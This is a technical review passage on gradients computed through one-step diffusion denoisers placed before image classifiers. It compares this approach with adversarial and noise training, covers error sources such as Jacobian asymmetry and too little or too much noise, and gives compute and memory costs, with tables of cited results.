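To test the signal hypothesis, Srinivas and colleagues made pictures containing a handwritten digit and the letter "A", with the letter placed at random above or below the digit. The letter was always the same, so it was a known distractor. An ordinary ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. This supports the hypothesis for images in which signal and distractor are clearly separated, as they rarely are in photographs.

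### What a denoiser leaves in the gradient

The standard denoiser receives no label, so J cannot suppress a natural change just because it is irrelevant to the class. This is an inference from the covariance formula and the signal theorem, not a published finding. Neither Srinivas and colleagues nor Sastry and colleagues tested it.

An example with three independent coordinates shows the effect. The first is the signal, the second is the background, and the third is a direction in which natural pictures hardly vary. The data are Gaussian with variances 1, 1 and 0.001, and σ is 0.5, so each eigenvalue of J is v/(v + 0.25), where v is the variance of that coordinate. The classifier's gradient in this example is (1, 1, 5).

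| Coordinate | Data variance | Eigenvalue of J | Gradient before J | Gradient after J | Share of squared length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.7% → 50% |
| Background | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.7% → 50% |
| Off-manifold | 0.001 | 0.004 | 5 | 0.02 | 93% → 0.03% |

The denoiser removes nearly all of the off-manifold part of the gradient, but the background component is still as large as the signal component. If the true class depends only on the first coordinate, an ideal noise-trained classifier would have zero gradient in the other two. A penalty on gradient length during training would also push the background component towards zero, because it adds length without improving accuracy. But if the background predicts the label in the training data, adversarial training may keep that component because it helps classification.

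J can also introduce background that g lacked. If signal and background have a correlation of 0.5 in the data, a gradient of (1, 0) in those two coordinates becomes about (0.76, 0.10). This isn't necessarily an error, because a correlated background provides evidence about a noisy signal, and an ideal noise-trained classifier would use it too.

How much of J relates to the classes at all? The covariance of the candidate clean pictures is the average covariance within each class plus the covariance of the class averages. Let J_c be the Jacobian of a denoiser that considers only candidates of class c, and let q_c be the exact noisy-image gradient ∇ log p_σ(c | x). The class average D_c(x) differs from D(x) by σ²q_c, so

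J = Σ_c p(c | x) J_c + σ² Σ_c p(c | x) q_c q_cᵀ

Only the second sum comes from differences between classes. When the noise is weak enough that the class is almost certain, this sum nearly vanishes, and J mostly passes variation within one class, such as pose, lighting and background. Any information about what separates the classes must then come from g. Giving the denoiser the label wouldn't solve this, because it would leave only J_c, which keeps the background variation and lacks the between-class part.

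### Adversarially trained guidance classifiers

The two approaches can be compared in practice through image generation. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) starts from an earlier proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy. Ordinary training therefore doesn't ensure that the gradients are useful. Adversarial training does constrain them, because the attack follows the gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives the same reason for using an adversarially trained classifier as a guide.

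An existing adversarially trained classifier was unsuitable because it had not learned to classify noisy pictures. Kawar and colleagues therefore trained one that also receives the diffusion timestep. They added a random amount of noise to each training picture, attacked the noisy version, and stopped the attack as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without this early stop, heavy noise and a full attack together could be too hard for the network early in training. The resulting classifier has no denoiser in front of it.

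Guiding an ImageNet diffusion model at 128 × 128 pixels with the adversarially trained classifier, instead of the noise-trained classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol, improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82. Recall, roughly the share of real pictures that fall among the generated ones, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. People in an opinion survey preferred the pictures made with the adversarially trained classifier. Its published gradients also look clearer, although that comparison is again by eye.

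Sastry and colleagues compared this approach with their denoising-augmented classifier at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Guidance classifier | Input | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | noisy picture | 5.46 | 194.5 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Adversarially trained | noisy picture | 5.44 | 142.6 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Denoising-augmented | noisy and denoised picture | 5.24 | 201.7 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

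The denoising-augmented classifier has the best FID and inception score, but the adversarially trained classifier was at a disadvantage. Nobody had evaluated it at this resolution, so Sastry and colleagues fine-tuned the public version for 50,000 steps. It had lower precision and higher recall than the noise-trained classifier, whereas Kawar and colleagues found the opposite.

Weaker guidance usually produces lower precision and higher recall. In Kawar and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the unguided diffusion model had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.65. The adversarially trained classifier may just have needed a larger multiplier on its gradient at the new resolution. Sastry and colleagues report only one result for it, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the quality of the gradient's direction and how much from the strength of the guidance.

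The table also doesn't measure gradient alignment. FID and inception score evaluate finished pictures, and the diffusion model already received the class label. All three classifiers were trained on noisy pictures, and none was an off-the-shelf classifier behind a denoiser. So the comparison doesn't show whether filtering an ordinary gradient through J works better or worse than adversarial training.

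A direct comparison of the gradients would also have to account for differences in confidence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that robust networks give correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures a probability of 60–70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The gradient of log p(c) is a weighted sum of differences between class-score gradients, and the weights add up to 1 − p(c). This total is 0.3 to 0.4 for the robust networks and at most 0.05 for a network that is at least 95% certain. The lengths of the log-probability gradients can therefore differ by a factor of several even if the class-score gradients are equally long.

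### Whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust

If robust classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients, does training a classifier to have such gradients make it robust? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, the published version of a 2022 paper discussed earlier, tested this without training on attacked or noisy pictures. For each training picture and each class c, they chose a target direction t_c and minimised

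classification loss + λ Σ_c (1 − cos(∇z_c, t_c))

where z_c is the class score and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The second term constrains the gradient's direction but not its length.

The most principled targets were the differences between a diffusion model's class-conditional and unconditional scores. Three simpler targets pointed from the training image towards an arbitrary example of the class, the class average, or the nearest of a limited set of examples from the class.

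They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. One test allowed changes of Euclidean length 0.5, and the other let each colour value change by up to 8/255. These are CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Attack of length 0.5 | Attack of 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, towards one example | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
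| ResNet-18, towards class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-18, towards nearest example | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-18, towards diffusion gradients | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (length 0.5) | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (8/255) | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| ViT, ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| ViT, towards diffusion gradients | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| ViT, adversarial (length 0.5) | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |

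The increase in robustness is large and also appeared on other datasets and architectures. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under the Euclidean attack rose from 2.4% to 25.2%. On STL, the diffusion targets gave 66.0%, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. STL has only 5,000 training pictures, which favours the diffusion targets because adversarial training needs a lot of data. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training against the Euclidean attack gave better accuracy on both clean pictures and attacks of length 0.5. Under attacks of length 1, its accuracy was 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the classifier trained towards diffusion gradients.

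Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger λ gave more recognisable gradients and more robustness. Adding the alignment term to adversarial training raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 60.8% to 61.7%. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the 8/255 attack from 43.5% to 45.8%.

The simple targets suggest, however, that some of the robustness may come from steady gradients rather than recognisable ones. Pointing every gradient towards a single arbitrary example of the class gave 46.6%, which is most of the gain achieved with the diffusion targets. The direction from x to a fixed picture r is r − x, which changes very little when x changes slightly. If the gradients matched these targets in length as well as direction, the difference between the scores of classes a and b would have the gradient r_a − r_b everywhere, and the boundary between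 the classes would be flat. Ordinary networks have boundaries that bend sharply around the training pictures, which makes them easy to attack. Training towards directions that are equally steady but look meaningless would help to separate the two explanations, but Ganz and colleagues don't report such a test.

Sastry and colleagues cite their gradient pictures as further evidence that robustness and aligned gradients occur together. For a denoised classifier, though, aligned gradients are little evidence that the classifier itself is robust. Ganz and colleagues changed the classifier's weights, so its own gradient had to improve. A denoiser can make the pipeline's gradient look aligned through its Jacobian J while the classifier itself remains as easy to attack as before.

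*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes building alignment into networks and comparing them with networks made robust by other means. *Persistent Classification* (2024) adds a loss term for alignment and measures the result by dividing the gradient's length by the length of its projection onto the manifold. A ratio of 1 means the gradient lies entirely in the manifold. This avoids judging pictures by eye, but the projection uses one set of directions extracted from the whole dataset, so it can't account for how a curved manifold's directions change from one picture to the next.

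*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines adversarial training with a different use of a diffusion model. During training, the classifier receives an attacked picture and learns to produce internal features that match those a frozen diffusion model computes from a noisy version of the original. This transfers knowledge about natural pictures into the classifier's weights but doesn't specify what its gradients should be, so if the method made the classifier more robust, that wouldn't show that aligned gradients were the cause.

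## When the gradient misleads

The gradient through the denoiser changes with each draw of noise, so someone who sees only one gradient can't tell which of its features come from the image and which come from the noise.

### How many draws to average

Let m be the average gradient over all draws. A single draw gives m plus a random part with mean squared length V, and averaging N independent draws reduces this to V/N. How the gradient looks depends on the ratio r = V/|m|². If the random parts spread over many directions, they are almost perpendicular to m and to each other. Two single-draw gradients then have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + r), and the average of N draws has a cosine similarity with m of about 1/√(1 + r/N).

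Comparing two gradients therefore gives a rough idea of how many draws to average. The last four columns show how closely the average of N draws should match m:

| Similarity of two single-draw gradients | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Averaging a hundred draws gives a close estimate of the mean gradient even when the similarity between two individual gradients is only 0.1. Because the denoiser Jacobian J confines the gradients to fewer directions, the similarity of any one pair is unreliable, and comparing several pairs is safer. Splitting the draws in half and comparing the two averages is a simple way to check the result.

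A few copies can also dominate the average. Suppose the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.99 for nine copies and 0.1 for the tenth. The gradient of the log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, so if the class-score gradients are about equally long, the tenth copy's gradient is 90 times as long as each of the others and makes up about 91% of the total length. Weighting each copy by its class probability, which gives the gradient of the averaged probability, reduces this share to about half. Displaying the class score's gradient instead removes the factor.

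Part of the variation between draws comes from the denoiser's Jacobian J. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) extends the covariance identity to higher moments. It proves that, for an ideal denoiser, the posterior covariance changes with the noisy picture at a rate equal to the third central moment of the candidate clean pictures, divided by σ². The third moment measures how lopsided the candidates are around their average. When they are lopsided, J changes from draw to draw. For Gaussian data the third moment is zero, so J is the same for every draw and all the variation comes from the classifier's gradient g.

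Averaging removes only random error. An error that affects every draw in the same way, such as a systematic fault in the denoiser, remains in the average no matter how many draws are used.

### Too little noise and too much

With very weak noise, J lets the classifier's speckle through. For Gaussian data, J halves the gradient in any direction in which clean pictures vary with a standard deviation of σ. With pixels from 0 to 1, σ = 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps. Fine texture and camera noise can be that strong, so J would let through much of the speckle that resembles them. If the gradient looks the same before and after multiplication by J, the noise is too weak. Passing a random vector through J is a good way to set the noise level, because a useful denoiser should remove most of the vector's length.

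With strong noise, the denoised picture may no longer show the right object. The experiments of Carlini and colleagues give an idea of how often this happens. The table shows the share of pictures for which the vote over noisy copies still certifies the correct class, even at radius zero:

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy without noise (%) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
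| BEiT large, ImageNet | 88.6 | 82.8 | 77.1 | 60.0 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.9 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 49.5 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 83.8 | 65.8 | 33.2 |

No single noise level suits every dataset. The same noise degrades small CIFAR-10 pictures more than larger ImageNet ones, probably because each object covers fewer pixels over which the noise can average out. At σ = 1.0, the pipeline fails to certify the correct class for 40% of ImageNet pictures and for two thirds of CIFAR-10 pictures with the Wide-ResNet. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise the diffusion model sometimes generates features of another class, which the classifier then recognises. A gradient for the original class is then hard to interpret, because it describes how to change a picture that already looks like something else.

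It therefore helps to show the denoised picture next to the gradient and to report how many draws receive each label. Sastry and colleagues observe that one-step denoised pictures that have changed class also tend to look poor, which gives a viewer some warning and is an advantage over the full chain. Discarding the copies with the wrong label is not a good remedy, because the remaining copies no longer represent how the pipeline responds to noise at that level.

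An eigenvalue of J above 1 is another warning sign, because it can occur when the candidates fall into separate groups. Manor and Michaeli's method finds the directions with the largest eigenvalues without computing the whole matrix. Adding such a direction to the denoised picture and separately subtracting it from the same picture gives two pictures that show how the candidates differ. If they look like different classes, the noise is probably too strong for the gradient to be informative about either class.

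### Errors in the denoiser Jacobian

An ideal denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric and equal to a covariance, but the Jacobian J of a trained network may be neither. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient g by the transpose of J. The result, Jᵀg, is still the exact gradient of the pipeline, but it may differ from Jg, which is what remains of g after denoising.

The true score has a symmetric derivative because the score is itself the gradient of a single function, the log-density. Most diffusion networks output a noise estimate directly, and nothing in their design makes it the gradient of any function. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, measure the resulting asymmetry with

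E[ ‖M − Mᵀ‖² / (4‖M‖²) ],

where M is the Jacobian of the estimated score and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose transpose is its negative. The measure is the antisymmetric part's share of the squared size, so it runs from 0 for a symmetric matrix to 1 for a purely antisymmetric one.

For ordinary networks trained on two-dimensional toy datasets, the measured asymmetry was 0.0014 for data in eight Gaussian clusters and 0.082 for data along spirals. Multiplying a random vector by a matrix with asymmetry a and by its transpose gives two results with a typical cosine similarity of about 1 − 2a. The angle between them is therefore about 4 degrees for the clusters and 33 degrees for the spirals. Toy data are weak evidence of the size of the error for photographs, but these results show that it can differ greatly between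 datasets.

The relative asymmetry can be much larger for a denoiser than for the score. J equals I + σ²M, and adding I leaves the antisymmetric part of σ²M unchanged but makes the whole matrix much smaller. If 5% of J's eigenvalues are near 1 and the rest are near 0, the corresponding eigenvalues of σ²M are near 0 and −1. The squared size of σ²M is then 19 times that of J, so an asymmetry of 0.0014 in the score becomes about 0.027 in J.

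The classifier's gradient isn't a random vector either. Its speckle lies mostly in directions that J should suppress, where even a small error can matter. The earlier two-coordinate example had eigenvalues of 0.80 and 0.038, and J turned g = (1, 10) into (0.80, 0.38). Now suppose the trained denoiser makes one mistake and lowers its estimate of the first coordinate by 0.3 for every unit increase in the second:

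J = [0.80, −0.30; 0, 0.038]

The asymmetry of this matrix is only 0.06, but backpropagation gives Jᵀg = (0.80, 0.08), while Jg = (−2.2, 0.38) points in almost the opposite direction. Averaging the two products removes the antisymmetric part, but the result, (−0.70, 0.23), is further from the ideal gradient than Jᵀg is, because the symmetric part is also wrong.

The asymmetry of J is easy to estimate. For a random vector v, backpropagation gives Jᵀv. Manor and Michaeli approximate the other product with two runs of the denoiser,

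Jv ≈ (D(x + cv) − D(x))/c,

where c is a small number. The average of |Jv − Jᵀv|² over random vectors, divided by four times the average of |Jv|², is then an estimate of the asymmetry of J.

A symmetric J can still be wrong. In Chao and colleagues' tests, networks that were symmetric by design assigned lower likelihood to both toy datasets than ordinary networks did. As a compromise, they propose training an ordinary network with a penalty on asymmetry. On the eight clusters, the penalty lowered the measure only from 0.00142 to 0.00138, which is well within the uncertainty. However, they report better image generation on several benchmarks of small images.

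Training a denoiser on squared error penalises mistakes in the denoised picture but not in its derivatives, so D can be accurate while J is not. Two properties of an ideal J are useful for catching such errors:

- An ideal J has no negative eigenvalues, so a negative dot product of g with the through-denoiser gradient shows that J is wrong at that noisy copy.
- The average eigenvalue of J over many noisy pictures should equal the denoiser's mean squared error per colour value, divided by σ². A mismatch shows that the denoiser isn't ideal, although errors of opposite sign can cancel in this average.

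Passing both tests doesn't prove that J is the posterior covariance. In the example above, the dot product is positive, at 1.6.

### Pictures the classifier was not trained on

The off-the-shelf classifier learned from sharp photographs, but the denoiser gives it blurred averages. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs differ from those in training while the task stays the same. If ε is the noise added to a clean picture x₀, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised picture is

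D(x) = x₀ + σ(ε − ε̂)

The classifier receives the clean picture plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the Euclidean distance and the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between the clean and denoised versions both grew with the noise level.

Hedayatnia and colleagues attribute the shift to misestimated noise. A better diffusion model would not fully remove it, because even an ideal one returns an average of the candidate images and can't recover the exact noise. They also suggest turning the diffusion model into a consistency model, which produces a sharp image in one step. Its output would look more like the classifier's training data, but it would no longer be the average of the candidates, so the model's Jacobian would not be the posterior covariance.

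The usual fix is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. The ViT gained only 2.5 points, probably because its broader pretraining had already made it less sensitive to the shift.

Hedayatnia and colleagues go further by fine-tuning on especially difficult cases. They use the gradient through the denoiser to adjust the noise so that the denoised picture is harder to classify, then train on the result. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at radius 0.5.

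| Classifier and dataset | Off the shelf | Fine-tuned on denoised pictures | Fine-tuned on difficult denoised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.7 | 63.8 | – |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 63.0 | 65.5 | – |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| BEiT-v2 base, ImageNet | 62 | 68 | 74 |

The last two rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested only 500 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet pictures. The gain from ordinary fine-tuning is better established, because separate groups found it on different networks. Sastry and colleagues also compared a ViT trained partly on denoised pictures with an ordinary one, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The ViT trained partly on denoised pictures had higher certified accuracy at all six radii they tested, by 2.9 to 7.0 percentage points.

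Another of their experiments shows the mismatch without certificates. They averaged a classifier's predictions over the original picture and nine denoised versions of it, with timesteps up to 450. This lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 71.4%, but that of a ResNet-50 also trained on denoised pictures fell only from 76.0% to 75.1%.

The classifier's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether its gradient is misleading. At the last timestep, almost nothing of the original picture remains, so a well-calibrated classifier should give all the ImageNet classes roughly equal probability. Sastry and colleagues found that classifiers not trained on denoised pictures didn't do this. Such a classifier can favour a class, and produce a gradient for it, even when the denoised picture contains no evidence about the original.

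Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured the damage in other vision tasks. They put a one-step denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and trained separate output layers for classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel), depth estimation and image retrieval. They used timesteps 10 and 396. With the usual noise schedule, these correspond to a σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the stronger setting matches the highest noise level in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. These are the results for clean pictures with the largest version of DINOv2 they tested:

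| Task and measure | No denoising | σ ≈ 0.02 | σ ≈ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 97.5 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the correct regions (%) | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Retrieval, mean average precision (%) | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 |

Denoising hurt depth estimation most, increasing its error by 57%. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat, and the segmentation map came out empty. Blur alone doesn't seem to explain the losses. With the smallest DINOv2, a strong blur lowered classification accuracy only from 94.9% to 94.5%, while denoising at the higher noise level lowered it to 80.6%. The denoised pictures had evidently lost or changed content that the blurred ones kept. The relative losses were similar for all three network sizes.

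The weaker noise hardly affected any task, but at that level J filters little of the gradient. A noise level in between is probably best for an off-the-shelf network, and it may have to be lower for depth or segmentation than for classification.

All these experiments measure output accuracy, not gradient quality. In theory, training the classifier on denoised pictures also improves the gradient, because it closes the linearisation gap. But it changes the classifier's weights, so the new gradient explains the fine-tuned classifier, and the original may rely on different features.

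### What a recognisable gradient explains

The recognisable structure in these gradients can come from the diffusion model alone, although people often read a clear gradient as an explanation of what the classifier used. Manor and Michaeli's method for finding the main directions of the posterior covariance is good evidence of this, because it involves no classifier. It starts with vectors of Gaussian noise and repeatedly multiplies them by J, restoring their length and keeping them perpendicular after each round. For noisy photographs of faces, the resulting directions changed the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips or how far the mouth was open.

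This resembles the test of passing a random vector through J, but repeating the multiplication makes the effect much stronger. After ten rounds, a component whose eigenvalue is half the largest shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size relative to the leading component. The through-denoiser gradient multiplies g by J only once, so more of g remains. The faces show that the denoiser can supply recognisable features, but they don't measure how much it supplies in a typical gradient.

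A denoiser can also hide a feature the classifier relies on. Suppose half the training pictures contain a faint mark that raises 100 colour values by 0.02 each, and the classifier has learned to use it. Assume the mark is unrelated to the rest of the picture. The mark has length 0.2, so the pictures have a variance of 0.01 in its direction. At σ = 0.5, the eigenvalue of J in that direction is at most about 0.04, so J removes at least about 96% of the mark's component of g, even if that component dominates g.

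The gradient is accurate for the denoised classifier, because the denoiser removes most of the mark before classification, but it would be falsely reassuring if the same classifier were used without a denoiser.

Displaying g next to the through-denoiser gradient, at the same scale, shows the filtering. A more direct test is to alter the highlighted region of the original picture, run the classifier without the denoiser, and compare the change in its output with the change from altering other regions of the same size. If the highlighted region matters no more than the others, the gradient is a poor explanation of the classifier, even if it clearly shows the object. The altered pictures may also look unlike the training data, so trying several kinds of alteration helps.

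A robustness certificate doesn't make the explanation more trustworthy. Tiny, rapid variations in the class scores can completely change the gradient while changing almost none of the labels that determine the certified radius.

### Gradients in tests of robustness

Researchers also use gradients to test whether a classifier withstands attack, by searching for a small change to the picture that makes the classifier fail. If they find one, the failure is real, even if the gradient was inaccurate. If they find none, the classifier may be robust, or the gradient may have led the search in the wrong direction. Faulty gradients therefore tend to make a defence look stronger than it is.

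This has happened with diffusion purification, a related defence that Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. It usually adds noise to a picture, then removes it over many steps before classification. Carlini and colleagues point out that its robustness had been tested with existing attacks, not proved. *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) found that faulty gradients had led earlier evaluations to overstate this robustness. It also found that exact gradients through the whole process act on the score model as well as the classifier. The defence relies on the diffusion model to remove harmful changes, so a change that redirects that model undermines the defence.

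*DiffBreak* studies multi-step purification, so its results don't transfer directly to a one-step denoiser. A single step leaves fewer places for gradient errors, but changes to the noisy image can still steer the denoiser's output, and a test that backpropagates only through the classifier doesn't account for this. Belousov and colleagues, who studied one-step denoising, found that weak noise did not protect DINOv2 adequately against stronger attacks, while strong noise protected it but caused the losses described above.

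Whether the code computes the right gradient is easy to check. Fix the noise δ, choose a random direction v and a small number c, and compare the dot product of v and the gradient with

(log p(c₀ | D(x + cv)) − log p(c₀ | D(x − cv))) / 2c,

where c₀ is the class. The two should agree closely for several random directions. The noise must be the same in both runs, or the difference between draws will swamp the effect of v.

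Diffusion code often clips the denoised picture to the valid brightness range, which sets the derivative to zero wherever the unclipped estimate fell outside it. This can remove large black or white areas from the classifier's gradient before it reaches J, leaving an outline of the picture that has nothing to do with the class. Comparing the gradients with and without clipping will reveal this, but the numerical check won't, because the zeros are correct for the clipped pipeline.

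A gradient can pass the numerical check and still be a poor guide to larger changes. In the example with two possible pictures, the correct gradient nearly vanished where the denoiser was almost certain, although a large enough change would still have changed the class. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The certificate from randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses no gradients, but it covers only the vote over noisy copies, not the prediction for a single copy.

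## What the gradient costs to compute

Computing one gradient through the denoiser takes four passes: forward through the denoiser, forward through the classifier, back through the classifier, and back through the denoiser. Each noise draw requires all four again because it produces a new denoised picture and a new Jacobian J. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws therefore takes 100 times as much computation as using a single draw.

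By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a gradient takes the equivalent of three forward passes. The rule comes from training, where the backward pass also computes derivatives for the network's weights. An input gradient doesn't need those, so it probably takes closer to two. The estimates below conservatively assume three.

### A time budget

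For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter denoiser and an 87-million-parameter ViT. An A100 data-centre GPU ran 825 pictures per second through both networks in batches of 1,000. At that rate, the 100,000 forward passes for one certificate take about 121 seconds. A hundred gradient draws take as long as 300 forward passes, or about 0.4 seconds, if memory allows large enough batches. Certifying one picture therefore takes as long as computing averaged gradients for about 330.

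For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32, with a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier, but this may be the time for the whole batch. At 1.5 seconds per image, one certificate with 10,000 passes would take over four hours, and certifying their 1,000 test images at three noise levels would take one A100 about 17 months. If 1.5 seconds is the time for a batch of 32, each image takes 47 milliseconds and the whole experiment about 16 days.

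Two other measurements support the second reading. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) reran the pipeline with a smaller classifier, and 10,000 passes took 3 minutes 52 seconds, or 23 milliseconds each. Sastry and colleagues took 0.5 seconds to classify a picture using nine one-step denoised copies, or about 56 milliseconds per copy, on a slower GPU.

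| Pipeline | GPU | Time per forward pass | 100 gradient draws (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues | A100 | 1.2 ms | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues | A800 | 0.5 ms | 0.2 s |
| ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | A100 | 47 ms (if 1.5 s is per batch) | 14 s |
| ImageNet, Lei and colleagues | A800 | 23 ms | 7 s |
| ImageNet, Sastry and colleagues | A40 | 56 ms | 17 s |

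The table only measures forward passes, but *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) provides an indirect check on the gradient estimates. It reports a time of 91 seconds per ImageNet picture for DPS, a picture-restoration method that takes a gradient through the denoiser at every step. If DPS ran for its usual 1,000 steps, each gradient took about 0.09 seconds, or 9 seconds per hundred, which is within the estimated range.

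On ImageNet, nearly all of this time goes to the denoiser. Lei and colleagues timed a classifier of their own, with as many parameters as the one they placed behind the denoiser, at about 0.6 milliseconds per pass, compared with 23 for the full pipeline. Choosing a smaller classifier therefore saves little time. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) replaced the 305-million-parameter classifier with one of 87 million and, after light fine-tuning, certified 71.9% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, but it still needed the 552-million-parameter denoiser.

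### Why memory runs out first

The backward pass needs the output of every layer from the forward pass, so these outputs, called activations, have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches their layer. A forward pass alone can discard them as it goes. The weights of the ImageNet denoiser take about 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. A noisy picture at 256 × 256 pixels takes less than a megabyte, but the output of a single layer with 256 channels at that resolution takes 67 megabytes, and the network has many layers.

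*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2-gigabyte diffusion model for 256 × 256 pictures needs up to 25 gigabytes of memory to backpropagate through five denoising steps, which suggests four to five gigabytes per step. If the figure is for one picture, a GPU with 80 gigabytes can compute gradients for 15 to 20 noisy copies at a time. *Anchored Inertial Proposals with Objective Verification for Diffusion-Prior Inverse Problems* (2026) compared six picture-restoration methods and found that the two that backpropagate through stored denoiser activations needed substantially more memory than the others.

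Memory limits the batch size but not the number of draws. The draws are independent, so a program can process a few at a time and add up the gradients. This can be slower, because small batches may leave part of the GPU idle.

Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory for each copy by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest. Suppose a network has 100 layers with outputs of equal size, and the program stores every tenth output. The backward pass then recomputes one block of ten layers at a time, so memory holds about 20 outputs instead of 100. Recomputing adds roughly one forward pass, so a gradient takes as much computation as about four forward passes instead of three. The memory saving is smaller in most diffusion networks, because they pass activations from early layers directly to late ones and their layers differ in size.

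Diffusion researchers often use another version of checkpointing, which stores only the noisy picture between denoising steps. *DITTO* (2024), a method for controlling music generation, and *Learnable Sparsity for Vision Generative Models* (2024) both do this. It reduces the memory needed for a long chain of steps to roughly what a single step needs. A one-step denoiser has only one step to begin with, so only checkpointing inside the network saves memory.

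### Compared with training a classifier and with more denoising steps

A noise-trained classifier needs no denoiser at test time. Lei and colleagues measured 80 seconds for 100,000 ImageNet passes, or 0.8 milliseconds each, 29 times as fast as the denoised pipeline. On CIFAR-10, the same number of passes took 4 seconds instead of 52. An adversarially trained classifier needs even less compute because its gradient at the clean picture requires no noise draws. One such gradient would take about 2.4 milliseconds on a network of the same speed, compared with 7 seconds for a hundred draws through the denoiser.

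These classifiers take more compute to train. In adversarial training, an attack of ten gradient steps makes each training step take about eleven times as much compute. Training on noisy pictures avoids this increase but still requires training or fine-tuning a network. Sastry and colleagues needed up to three days to fine-tune an ImageNet guidance classifier. In three days, a single GPU could compute 100-draw gradients through the denoiser for roughly 15,000 to 37,000 pictures. For a few thousand pictures, using the denoiser is therefore likely to take less compute than training a new classifier. The denoising-augmented classifier of Sastry and colleagues requires both training and gradients through the denoiser.

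Lei and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both approaches. They pretrained a network to give similar internal representations to pictures with slightly different amounts of noise, then fine-tuned it to classify noisy pictures. The network certified 62.6% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 61.0% for their rerun of the denoised pipeline, and 10,000 passes took 6 seconds instead of 232 seconds. They didn't examine its gradients.

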